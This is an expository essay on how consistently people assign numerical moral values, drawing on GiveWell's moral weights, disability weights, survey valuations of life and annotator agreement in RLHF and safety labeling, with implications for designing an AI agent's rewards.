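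For our eight people, the median exchange rate is 56, and adding the ninth lowers it to 50. The geometric mean would have dropped further, from 53 to 42. Because the median resists unusual values, it also protected GiveWell from a mistake in 2018, when one person had entered some moral weights wrongly. GiveWell (2018) reported in its log of that year's changes that correcting them did not change the median results.

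A median still depends on whose answers it includes. In November 2018, GiveWell removed one person from the model and added five, and the estimates for the four deworming charities rose by about 11 per cent. Staff also supplied judgments about evidence, so this rise can't be attributed to moral weights alone. Staff later revised their moral weights, and that change alone raised the estimate for Helen Keller International by 12.7 per cent and lowered the one for the Against Malaria Foundation by 1.4 per cent.

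By August 2019, GiveWell's weights were 1 for doubled consumption, 47 for a young child's death and 85 for the death of someone older. GiveWell then stopped relying on staff values. GiveWell (2025) says that staff have limited insight into the lives of the people affected, and that staff changes sometimes produced substantially different weights from one year to the next. After a survey of people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya, it raised the weights for both kinds of death to 100.

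GiveWell later adjusted these figures for age with a formula that gives 60 per cent of the weight to a survey of about seventy large donors, 30 per cent to years of life lost and 10 per cent to one staff member whose weights were near the median. The value of a life now rises from 84 for a newborn to 134 for a five-year-old, then falls to 86 at forty. All eight people on the 2017 sheet had valued older people's lives more than young children's. The current weights mostly reverse this, with 116 for a child under five who would have died of malaria and 73 for someone older.

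GiveWell says it is unsatisfied with this method, and it no longer relies on a single exchange rate. In September 2025, it announced that it would judge programmes that raise incomes as though saving a life were worth about 50 years of doubled consumption, half its usual rate (GiveWell, 2025). It explained that some of its donors, some of its staff and some of the people its programmes help value income more highly than its standard weights imply. After more than a decade of work on the question, GiveWell has concluded that one number doesn't represent these people's values well enough. An agent that maximises a single total would need a rule for when to use each rate.

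### Six researchers and fifteen works

The GiveWell staff compared a handful of outcomes. With a longer list, small differences in how people judge ratios can build up into enormous ones, as they did in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022). Sempere asked six researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to value fifteen pieces of writing, ranging from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory.

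Each researcher worked alone for an hour or two with a program that showed two works at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. The program chose the pairs so that nobody's preferences could be circular. Sempere then set the value of one work in the middle of the list to 1 and calculated the others from the chains of comparisons that connected them to it. For example, if someone said B was 5 times as valuable as N, and N was 4 times as valuable as A, then B was worth 20 times as much as A. Where several chains led to the same work, Sempere took the geometric mean of their results.

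The researchers ranked the works similarly, with a few exceptions. For instance, one researcher thought their own forum question was quite valuable, while another thought it had hardly any value. But their ratios differed by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). One researcher valued the best work about 100,000 times as much as the worst, a range of 5.1 orders of magnitude. For another, the range was 12.6 orders, or a factor of about four trillion. The average range was 7.6 orders.

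Different units can't explain this disagreement, because Sempere gave everyone the same reference work. The researchers differed in how steeply their values rose, like designers A and C in the office robot example. Ranking fifteen works leaves fourteen steps between the worst and the best. If all the steps were equal, a researcher with a range of 5.1 orders of magnitude would value each work at about 2.3 times the one below it, and a researcher with a range of 12.6 would value it at about 8 times. Over fourteen steps, this modest difference compounds to a factor of about 30 million.

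The researchers also contradicted themselves. One gave ratios of 2, 100 and 2 for three neighbouring steps, which multiply to 400, but put the ratio between the two ends at 33 when comparing them directly. Another tried hard to be consistent and mostly succeeded, but for one pair of works the direct answer was 10, while multiplying the steps between them gave 50,000. So some of the disagreement between researchers must be noise in each researcher's own answers. Sempere had planned to use the group's average as a standard for judging new projects, but after seeing the results decided to look for better ways of asking first.

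There are good reasons to think designers of moral rewards would do better than this. The value of research depends mostly on facts that are hard to know, such as who read it and what they did differently, so two people with identical values could disagree about it by a factor of a thousand. A broken arm is much easier to picture than the effects of a paper. Some participants were also unsure what "value" meant, since the credit for a discovery depends on whether somebody else would soon have made it anyway. Participants had only an hour or two, which is very little time for such a task.

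But like designers, the researchers were experts who had no market price or agreed scale to consult, and they had to say how many times as good one thing was as another. A designer who rates a bruise five times as bad as a lie, a broken arm ten times as bad as a bruise, and a death a thousand times as bad as a broken arm is building the same kind of chain, and should also compare a death with a lie directly.

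### Disability weights

When GiveWell values an illness or injury today, it usually starts from a disability weight, a number from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). The weights come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which is also the source of the 0.338 in the staff's columns. GiveWell then multiplies the weight by 2.3, its value for a year of healthy life. The study's 2013 round gave fistula a weight of 0.342, so by this method a year without fistula is worth about 0.8 years of doubled consumption, near the bottom of the range of values that GiveWell's staff had chosen themselves.

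Health professionals set the first of these weights. For the version of the study published in 1996, Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez used a panel that met in Geneva in 1995 and assessed 22 conditions using the person trade-off method, in which panelists give exchange rates directly. For blindness, for example, they compared extending the lives of 1,000 healthy people by a year with two alternatives, which were extending the lives of some larger number of blind people by a year and giving some number of blind people their sight for a year.

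Suppose a panel member has no preference in the first question when there are 2,500 blind people. A year of a blind person's life then counts as 1,000 / 2,500 = 0.4 of a healthy year, and the weight of blindness is 0.6. If the same person has no preference in the second question at 5,000, the weight is 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.2. The panel members had to notice such conflicts, discuss them and revise their answers until the two weights agreed.

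Murray and Lopez reported that different panels arrived at similar weights. However, discussion brings people's answers closer together and the procedure forced each person to be consistent, which weakens this evidence of agreement. In 1999, Bedirhan Üstün and colleagues tested the agreement by asking 241 people in 14 countries, including health professionals, policymakers and people with disabilities, to rank 17 conditions by how disabling they were. The rankings were fairly similar, but the researchers thought the differences between countries were large enough to cast doubt on the idea that experts' weights hold everywhere.

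Another objection was moral. Trude Arnesen and Erik Nord pointed out in 1999 that some people will refuse to value a blind person's life below anybody else's and will answer 1,000 to the first question, which implies a weight of 0 for blindness. To be consistent, they would then have to say that giving blind people their sight does no good. Many people find it reasonable to think both that blind people's lives are worth just as much and that curing blindness is worth a lot, but the panel's procedure did not allow for that view.

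The 2010 round replaced the panel with members of the public, partly because it was hard to see why a few health professionals should decide for everyone. Trade-offs between thousands of lives are difficult to explain in a household survey, so Joshua Salomon and colleagues (2012) instead described two people with different health problems and asked which was healthier. About 13,900 people answered in household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and another 16,300 answered online.

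A statistical model turned these ordinal judgments into cardinal ones. If 95 per cent of people think the first person is healthier, the model places the two conditions far apart, and if only 55 per cent do, it places them close together. To fix the conditions' positions on a scale between full health and death, the researchers asked some of the online participants to compare programmes that prevented deaths with programmes that prevented illness.

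Salomon and colleagues found strong agreement between surveys. Each survey's results correlated with the combined results of all the surveys at 0.9 or more, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. These correlations are slightly inflated because the combined data included each survey. Like the correlations between group averages in the Texas punishment data, they don't measure how closely two individuals would agree. The method couldn't have measured that, since hardly anyone gave a number. It also depends on disagreement, because if everyone had answered every pair alike, the model could have ranked the conditions but not estimated how far apart they were.

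Averages over this many people are very stable as long as the question stays the same. For the 2013 round, the researchers added about 30,000 people from four European countries, and the weight for fistula moved only from 0.338 to 0.342. Changing the question had a far greater effect. The new weights correlated with the panel-based ones at 0.70, and many mild conditions received much lower weights than before. The weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 to about 0.2, so preventing a year of blindness counted for a third as much. Part of the reason may be that a blind person can be in excellent health, so asking "Who is healthier?" is different from asking how much restoring someone's sight would be worth.

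## How one person's numbers change with time and wording

A single designer's numbers can shift when the question changes, as the weight for blindness did, or even when nothing has changed. Carol's penalty for the injured child was −50 on Monday and −400 on Thursday. Until we know how large such shifts are, we can't tell how much of the gap between two designers comes from disagreement.

### How inconsistency limits agreement

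If Carol's penalties barely match the ones she gave last week, they can't match Ana's very closely either. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect in 1904. Let *r*(Ana) be the correlation between Ana's list of penalties and the list she gives when asked again, and *r*(Carol) the same for Carol. Then, on average,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*(Ana) × *r*(Carol))

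The true correlation between two designers is the one we would find if each answered many times and we compared their averages. It can't exceed 1, so the correlation we can expect to observe is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities.

Suppose both women have a reliability of 0.8, and their lists correlate at 0.6. The ceiling is 0.8, so the true correlation is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. This division is called the correction for attenuation. If Carol's reliability were only 0.5, the ceiling would be 0.63, and the same observed correlation would mean their settled views were almost identical.

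The correction depends on accurate reliability figures. If Carol remembers Monday's answers and repeats them, she looks more reliable than she is, and the corrected figure comes out too low. If she really changed her mind in between, the corrected figure comes out too high.

### The same kidney patients, up to twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, ran two online studies asking people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and how many people depended on them. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the second study. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make the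 repeats harder to notice. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for the other, but many dropped out, and the results come from the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers.

When nearly everyone favoured the same patient, at least 99 per cent of answers matched the person's own usual choice. In the pairs that divided participants, between 10 and 14 per cent of answers went against the person's usual choice (the abstract gives 10 to 18 per cent). Random answers would do so about 40 per cent of the time, because the usual choice is whichever the person made more often. In one of these pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years and had waited three. Participants chose the first patient 53 per cent of the time.

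From the averages and standard deviations for the second study, we can estimate how often two answers to the same pair would match.

| Pair that divided participants | Same person, two occasions | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| First | 79% | 53% |
| Second | 80% | 50% |
| Third | 82% | 60% |

Two different people gave the same answer about half the time, as expected by chance, or slightly more often. People asked again repeated their own answer about four times in five. By this estimate, lasting differences between people account for somewhat more than half of the variance in the answers, and people changing their own answers accounts for the rest.

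Boerstler and colleagues fitted statistical models to people's answers and used them to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person in different sessions agreed on 80 to 81 per cent of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73 to 75 per cent. The real gap is probably wider, because the models compared within one person were each fitted to a single session and so contained more error than the models compared between people, which were fitted to all of a person's sessions. Even simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule produced models that agreed only 88 to 89 per cent of the time.

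Haste doesn't seem to explain why people were inconsistent. In the second study, they took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, and they rarely used a button that let them go back and change an answer. They were least consistent when, judging by their other answers, they considered the two patients almost equally deserving. Someone who is indifferent between two patients can choose differently every day without changing their opinion of either.

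The same would happen with exchange rates. Suppose Carol thinks a broken arm is about as bad as 20 bruises. She will answer consistently if asked to compare it with 2 bruises or with 200, but she may waver at 18 or 22, and we need those close comparisons to pin down her rate. Boerstler and colleagues make the same point about kidney allocation, where the hardest pairs reveal the most about how a person decides but also produce the least stable answers.

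### Retests of numerical ratings

Choosing between two patients is simpler than writing a number. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"). The same people rated the dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed.

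The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66. About half of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint. When 241 of the participants returned for a third round, their ratings correlated at 0.74 with those from the second round.

Most of the changes look like wavering. People who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again, whereas we would expect people who had changed their minds after more thought to keep their new opinions. Those who said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas accounted for only about 17 per cent of the changes. Averaging can reduce the effect of wavering. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of two answers would have a reliability of 0.80, and the average of three 0.85.

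Answers to sacrificial dilemmas don't seem unusually unstable, even though the dilemmas are deliberately hard. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected retest correlations for several moral questionnaires, which ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that answers to dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two such questionnaires.

We can't put 0.66 directly into Spearman's formula for Ana and Carol. It measures how well one answer distinguishes people who disagree about the same dilemma, while the formula requires a measure of how consistently one person scores a whole list of outcomes. A designer's list that runs from a lie to a death would probably have a higher retest correlation, for the same reason that a wide range of harms raises an ICC, but a list of similar harms could easily have a lower one.

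A seven-point scale also limits how far an answer can move, so it couldn't record a jump like Carol's from −50 to −400. This research seems to lack retests of moral numbers on a scale with no limits. The nearest evidence comes from Sempere's six researchers, some of whose ratios contradicted each other within a single sitting.

### Two values for the same child's life

GiveWell raised its weights for deaths after funding a survey by IDinsight, which interviewed about 1,820 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya in 2019. Redfern, Li and colleagues (2024) describe the two main methods in *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*.

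For one estimate, interviewers described a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and asked how much the respondent would pay for a medicine or vaccine that cut this to 15. Respondents would pay an average of a little over $200 to protect a child under five. It takes 200 such reductions to prevent one death on average, so IDinsight multiplied the average payment by 200 and got $40,763. Dividing this by $286, the estimated cost of doubling one poor person's consumption for a year, gives an exchange rate of 143.

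In the other method, respondents chose between programmes for their community. For example, one programme saved six children and gave $1,000 each to five families, while the other saved five children and gave $1,000 each to ten families. By varying the numbers, IDinsight estimated the value of a young child's life at $91,049, which is equivalent to 318 years of doubled consumption.

These estimates come from largely the same people, yet one is more than twice the other. The methods differ even more in the relative value they give to different lives. In Redfern and colleagues' figures, people valued saving a child under five 1.1 times as much as saving an adult under 40 when paying for medicine, and 9.1 times as much when choosing programmes.

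This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because what I would pay to protect my own child depends on how much money I have, while a choice for the community also involves fairness. But a designer who sets a penalty for a child's death usually hasn't been told which question to answer.

IDinsight tried more methods in pilots in Kenya, and its *Beneficiary Preferences* (2018) lists the median value of a life under each. These are some of the results from the final round.

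| Question | Median value of a life |
|---|---|
| How much would you pay for a drug that saves your child from certain death? | $204 |
| How much would you pay for a small reduction in risk? | $13,650 |
| Which of two programmes, each saving some lives and giving some cash? | $15,000 |
| Medicine for children or cash for poor families? | over $100,000 |
| Would you live in a safer village or a richer one? | over $2.2 million |

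The samples were small, but chance can't plausibly explain a range this wide. Many parents said they would pay whatever they could, so the $204 mostly reflects how little money they had rather than how much they cared about their children.

In six studies with 719 people, reported in *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that how the researchers asked could even change which of two acts people judged more moral.

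### Scope insensitivity

People's answers often change far less than the size of the problem they are asked about, an effect psychologists call scope insensitivity. In an experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

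Kahneman and colleagues argue that such sums express an attitude rather than a price. If people are reporting how strongly they feel about a drowning bird, the number of birds may hardly affect the sum.

The same thing happened in IDinsight's pilots. People who were first asked about a vaccine that prevented 1 death per 1,000 offered to pay $117 on average. Those first asked about one that prevented 30 deaths per 1,000 offered $254, only about twice as much for thirty times the benefit. Dividing each payment by the reduction in risk gives $117,000 per life for the weaker vaccine and about $8,500 for the stronger one. Only 94 people answered, and even the difference between $117 and $254 wasn't statistically significant.

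Confusion about small probabilities is part of the problem. GiveWell reports that only about 34 per cent of respondents in the main survey could say at first whether a risk of 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 was greater. But confusion can't be the whole explanation. When IDinsight put similar questions to Americans online, 70 per cent of them got the comparison right. They still offered only about 1.4 times as much for a reduction in risk that was 1.8 times as large.

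This makes it harder to use gambles to check a designer's numbers, as Bowling and colleagues' work suggests we could. A designer's answer about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a death may imply a penalty many times larger than the same designer's answer about a three-in-a-hundred chance. Scope insensitivity also matters when harms add up. Suppose a designer writes −50 for one injured person and, when asked separately, −100 for ten. An agent that applies the first number to each injury will subtract 500 for the ten, so its behaviour depends on which question the designer answered.

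### Coherent arbitrariness

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then gave the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth typically offered about three times as much as those in the bottom fifth. Yet nearly all the students offered more for a cordless keyboard than for a cordless trackball, and more for the better of two wines.

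In another experiment, students listened to an unpleasant noise through headphones. The researchers asked one group whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and another group whether they would for 50 cents. They then asked both groups what payment they would require for noises of different lengths. The 50-cent group asked for about one and a half times as much as the 10-cent group, but everyone wanted more for longer noises. Ariely and colleagues concluded that people's first number is partly arbitrary and that their later numbers are consistent with it.

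Other economists have found weaker effects. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported only slight anchoring in similar experiments with consumer goods. In 2014, Maniadis and colleagues repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that wasn't statistically significant. Random digits may influence people less than the original results suggest.

But the coherent part does appear in IDinsight's main survey. Interviewers asked each person to price two reductions in their own risk of death, one twice as large as the other, in random order. Redfern and colleagues report the average of the first answers and the average of all answers, so we can calculate the average of the second answers. The amounts are in dollars adjusted for local prices.

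| Group | Reduction of 5 in 1,000 | Reduction of 10 in 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller reduction first | $452 | $847 | 1.9 |
| Larger reduction first | $337 | $668 | 2.0 |
| First answers only | $452 | $668 | 1.5 |

Within each group, people offered about twice as much for twice the benefit. But the ratio falls to 1.5 when we compare only the first answers, which people gave with no earlier answer to scale from. The amount people offered for the same reduction also depended on which question came first.

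A designer may similarly start with a fairly arbitrary −50 for a bruise and then carefully scale every other penalty to it. The list will look consistent, but this doesn't show that the designer has thought about how large the penalties should be overall. As with the jurors' moduli, an arbitrary starting point doesn't change the exchange rates among harms.

### People who refuse to trade

In the choices between lives and cash, 38 per cent of respondents always picked the programme that saved more children, even when interviewers raised the offer to 10,000 cash transfers of $1,000 each, or $10 million in total. Another 8 per cent always chose the cash. The share who always refused the cash was 52 per cent in Ghana and 24 per cent in Kenya.

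Many of those who refused gave moral or religious reasons. One woman in Kenya said life "cannot be valued using cash". Others doubted that the cash would reach families or be well spent, which is a belief about the programme, not about the worth of a child. The wording also mattered. In the pilots, 79 per cent of 42 people always chose life when one programme bought medicine and the other gave cash, but only 19 per cent did so when both programmes saved some lives. IDinsight thinks the first version made it too obvious that choosing cash meant letting a child die.

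According to IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*, about a quarter of respondents in a 2025 pilot in Kenya still refused cash transfers no matter how many were offered, even though interviewers had tried several techniques for getting more realistic answers. When the choice was between cash and a young woman's access to family planning, nearly everyone refused the cash.

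If we take a refusal literally, the exchange rate is infinite, and a single infinite value makes the mean infinite. If we replace each refusal with a large number instead, the mean can depend almost entirely on the number we make up. Suppose that 38 people in 100 refuse and the other 62 all value a child's life at $30,000. The mean is about $400,000 if we count each refusal as $1 million, and about $3.8 million if we count it as $10 million.

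We could instead average the number of lives that each person considers equal to one dollar. A refusal then counts as zero, and the average is about one life per $48,000. The same hundred opinions therefore give an infinite value or a modest one, depending on whether we average dollars per life or lives per dollar. Leaving out the people who refused would give $30,000 per life, but would ignore more than a third of the group.

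The median works better as long as fewer than half of the people refuse. It would be finite for Kenya but not for Ghana, where a slight majority refused.

IDinsight instead used a statistical model that estimates how strongly people's choices respond to an extra life saved and to an extra cash transfer. Dividing the first effect by the second gives the value of a life in transfers. People who refuse to trade lives for cash don't respond to the transfers, so they push the second effect towards zero and the ratio becomes huge and unstable. The estimate for Kenya was 14.5 transfers per life, with a standard error of 67, and the estimate for Ghana was 201, with a standard error of 1,352. The figure of 318 years of doubled consumption combines these two countries' answers, so it is much less certain than it looks.

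An infinite penalty would also be useless to a robot. Nearly everything it does, including standing still, carries some tiny chance of contributing to a child's death, so every policy would have an expected total of minus infinity and the robot would have no reason to prefer one to another. Hardly anyone wants this, and the people who refused any amount of money for a child's life also named a finite sum when asked about reducing a risk. A designer who declines to put a number on a death may be willing to say how small the risk of death must be.

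## How far annotators agree when they rate AI outputs

Companies that train chatbots often ask people which of two answers to the same question is better, but seldom ask them to write down a penalty for a lie. A program infers numbers from the choices. Researchers call this preference learning and call the people who choose annotators or labelers. Nobody has to assign a number to a life or pick a starting number, but the program needs a rule for converting choices into numbers, and that rule also has moral consequences.

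### From choices to rewards

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure, known as RLHF. Annotators compare many pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. For example, one answer to "Who is the president of South Africa?" names Jacob Zuma, while the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the annotator prefers the second. Developers then make a reward model by replacing a language model's final layer with one that outputs a single number for each answer, and adjusting the model until its numbers fit the annotators' choices. The chatbot learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

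The standard rule for fitting numbers to choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If the rewards are equal, people choose A half the time. If A's reward is 1 point higher, they choose A 73 per cent of the time, and if it is 2.2 points higher, 90 per cent. The reward model infers these gaps from people's choices, much as the disability weights were estimated. Only the gaps affect the probabilities, so the choices don't determine the zero point here either.

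One point is the gap at which 73 per cent of choices favour the better answer. This is a strange unit for a moral reward because it measures how predictable a choice is, not how much is at stake. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares an answer with an obvious spelling error to one with dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone rejects both. If 99 per cent of people reject each of them, and people split 60 to 40 over whether a chatbot should tell a kind lie, then the spelling error produces as large a gap as the medical advice, and a larger one than the lie.

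| What is wrong with the worse answer | Share choosing the better one | Gap in reward |
|---|---|---|
| A spelling slip | 99% | 4.6 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 99% | 4.6 |
| A kind lie | 60% | 0.4 |

The model rates the slip exactly as bad as the dangerous advice and about eleven times as bad as the lie. Both camps may think the lie matters enormously, but their disagreement about it makes the gap in reward small. Preference learning therefore treats an issue that divides people as if little were at stake.

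Even these percentages are usually missing. Whitfill and Slocum point out that most datasets contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so the reward model has to estimate the percentages from similar pairs.

The share of people who agree partly indicates how strongly they prefer an answer. *ResponseRank* (2025) presents a method that uses this share to estimate strength, and it performed well on a dataset where response time was a poor indicator. The method can't show a difference in strength between the slip and the dangerous advice, though, because people agree equally about both.

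### What people would pay for a better answer

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no method can always pick the best model from ordinal judgments alone. Suppose two chatbots differ only in that the first answers a medical question better and the second answers a question about style better. Two developers agree on both comparisons, but one cares more about the medical question and the other about style. Their data are identical, so any algorithm must choose the same chatbot for both developers, and that choice will be wrong for one of them. Ana and Carol, who ranked the robot's three harms alike but valued them differently, would have the same problem.

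Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers to compare pairs of answers and state the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse. The labelers made over 25,000 of these judgments and reported that naming an amount took only 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing. In one example with a high value (6.34), the worse answer to a question about data structures was a spreadsheet error message. In one with a low value (0.13), both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly and one was a little more formal.

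Whitfill and Slocum put the labelers on a common scale by dividing each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This has roughly the same effect as ranking the Texans' dollar awards, except that it keeps the ratios between amounts. It would make designer B's penalties for the office robot identical to A's and would not change C's exchange rates.

A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with a squared error 55.92 per cent smaller than a model trained on choices alone. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that the amounts contain real information, but part of the improvement is unsurprising because they trained the first model to minimise the error they then measured. In a more convincing test, labelers priced answers to three questions and then said which of two chatbots, differing only on those questions, they preferred overall. Training on the amounts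 selected the preferred chatbot in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for training on the choices. So a labeler's amounts fit that labeler's own broader judgments.

Whitfill and Slocum report no coefficient for agreement between labelers on the amounts. They mention a "congruence" of about 67 per cent between labelers on a small separate set, but don't define the term. If it means that two labelers chose the same answer as better, random guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement, and the figure would not measure agreement on amounts. No two labelers priced the same pair of answers in the training data, so nobody can calculate agreement from it.

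This leaves open whether labelers agree on exchange rates. One labeler might pay ten times as much to remove a factual error as to remove an insult, another might do the reverse, and their combined data could look just as smooth. The rescaling may also have removed real differences, since a labeler who saw more serious errors would have a larger standard deviation. The labelers earned bonuses for congruence, which gave them a reason to guess what others would say. They also never paid the amounts they stated, and such amounts need not be proportional to value. Whitfill and Slocum argue that five dollars is really worth five times as much as one, but the Kenyans offered only twice as much for thirty times the protection.

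If all five labelers had priced the same few hundred pairs, twice each, the data could have answered the question.

### Physicians who judged the same answers

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is the largest recent study of disagreement among experts. It uses data from HealthBench, a collection of medical conversations for testing chatbots. Physicians answered a simpler yes-or-no question, whether a chatbot's answer met a written criterion. The study analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians, covering 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer judged on one of 34 criteria. Nearly all cases had exactly two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases.

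Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4 per cent of the variance in the decisions to physicians, some of whom pass more answers than others, and 15.8 per cent to criteria, some of which are harder to meet. They describe the remaining 81.8 per cent, the residual, as pattern noise plus occasion noise. This overstates the disagreement because their statistical model has no term for the case, so the residual also includes variance that arises because some answers meet a criterion and others don't.

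Disagreement between physicians on the same case accounts for roughly 61 per cent of the variance in their judgements, and differences between the cases account for the other 39 per cent. Two physicians who judge the same case differ about 22 per cent of the time. For yes-or-no decisions, the variance within a case is half that rate, or 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18.

| Source of variance | Share |
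|---|---|
| Physicians' general strictness | 2% |
| Criteria | 16% |
| Real differences between cases (estimate) | about 23% |
| Pattern differences and error (estimate) | about 59% |

By this estimate, the ICC for a single physician is about 0.39. Differences in strictness between physicians account for almost none of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusual physicians, the disagreement rate changed by 0.06 percentage points.

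Few of the factors tested explain which cases divide physicians. The criterion explains only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in disagreement, and the medical specialty explains very little. Physicians split in 28.0 per cent of cases where the conversation left out relevant facts or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2 per cent of cases where another group of physicians had found no uncertainty. Where that group had found only genuine medical uncertainty, the rate was 13.4 per cent. Physicians can apparently agree on how a chatbot should handle a question with no settled medical answer, as long as they know the patient's situation. Designers would probably also gain more from describing an injury fully than from debating ethics for longer.

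The effect of missing facts is clear, but it accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so it is unknown how much of the rest comes from physicians being inconsistent in their own judgments. It could be a lot, since pathologists in a study cited by Borgohain and Mariathas repeated their own diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time when they re-examined biopsies with atypical cells.

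The yes-or-no format may be one reason general strictness mattered so little. When Sadab and Sakhawat's three annotators scored emojis from 1 to 5, differences in how high they scored overall made up 29.1 per cent of the variance, excluding differences between the AI systems. Another 22.9 per cent came from their disagreements about particular sentences. With so few annotators, the AI systems' ranking depended on who was on the panel. Claude 3 Haiku ranked third of eight with the full panel, first without one annotator, and last without another.

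### Rating compared with choosing

Asking people to choose between two things removes differences in how high they score overall, because someone who gives everything a 4 still has to say which is better. To measure how much this helps, the same people must judge the same things both ways. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, did this with Chinese paintings. They recruited three panels of five specialists and gave each panel fifty paintings. The specialists scored each painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique. Two days later, they began comparing the same paintings in pairs, with ties allowed.

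Reference examples alone evidently don't make people use a scale the same way. All the specialists had seen reference paintings for each score and could look at them again at any time, yet their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and their share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10 to 81 per cent. The panels saw different paintings, which may account for part of this variation, but each panel's set included good, medium and poor work.

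The specialists agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Kendall's W for their rankings was 0.795 from comparisons and 0.697 from scores. All five gave the same answer for 42.4 per cent of pairs, but the same score for only 5.7 per cent of paintings. This second gap is partly due to comparisons having three possible answers and scores having five. When Zhao and colleagues converted each person's scores into the comparisons they implied, the gap was much smaller, with a kappa of 0.306 for the converted scores and 0.373 for the real comparisons.

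This modest gain took the specialists about 108 hours of comparing in total, against about 7 hours of scoring. Comparisons also produce an order without a scale, so Zhao and colleagues still needed the scores. They used paintings on which the specialists' scores had closely agreed as fixed points for the rest. Two statistical methods gave almost identical results with these fixed points but diverged without them.

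A panel setting moral rewards could work the same way. Its members would compare harms in pairs, then assign numbers to the few harms on which they already agree. These anchors would have to cover a far wider range than 1 to 5.

### Labels for safety and harm

People might agree more about danger than about paintings, which are a matter of taste. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported that people judging chatbot answers in general agreed with each other about 80 per cent of the time. In recent studies, agreement on safety has ranged from well above that to barely better than chance, depending on what the researchers asked people to label.

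In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators decided whether a safety system should allow, warn about, review or refuse each item in a large set of requests and answers. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) chose requests that a good safety filter had misclassified. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) covers ratings of how harmful models' outputs were.

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) studied harms to disabled people, such as telling a blind person to touch a hot pan to check an egg. Its four annotators all had experience of disability. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about suicide, psychosis and other mental health problems.

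| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Guarding with Judgment* | Which of four actions to take | 86% of 27,819 pairs of labels match |
| *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* | How harmful an output is | alpha 0.80 |
| Kim and colleagues | How harmful a request is, from 1 to 5 | alpha 0.63 |
| *Paved with True Intents* | Whether a borderline request is harmful | kappa 0.55 |
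| Kim and colleagues | How severe the harm is, on three scales | alpha 0.43 to 0.56 |
| Kim and colleagues | Whether an answer is harmful | kappa 0.31 |
| Jafari and colleagues | How severe the potential harm of an answer is | ICC 0.19 |

The coefficients aren't directly comparable, but much of the spread comes from the choice of items. In *Guarding with Judgment*, both annotators chose "allow" for more than half of the items, and many of those were probably easy. We estimate from the published counts that kappa for the four actions is between 0.7 and 0.8. Agreement is lower when all the items are borderline requests, because the easy cases are gone, just as the ICC is lower when the listed harms are similar.

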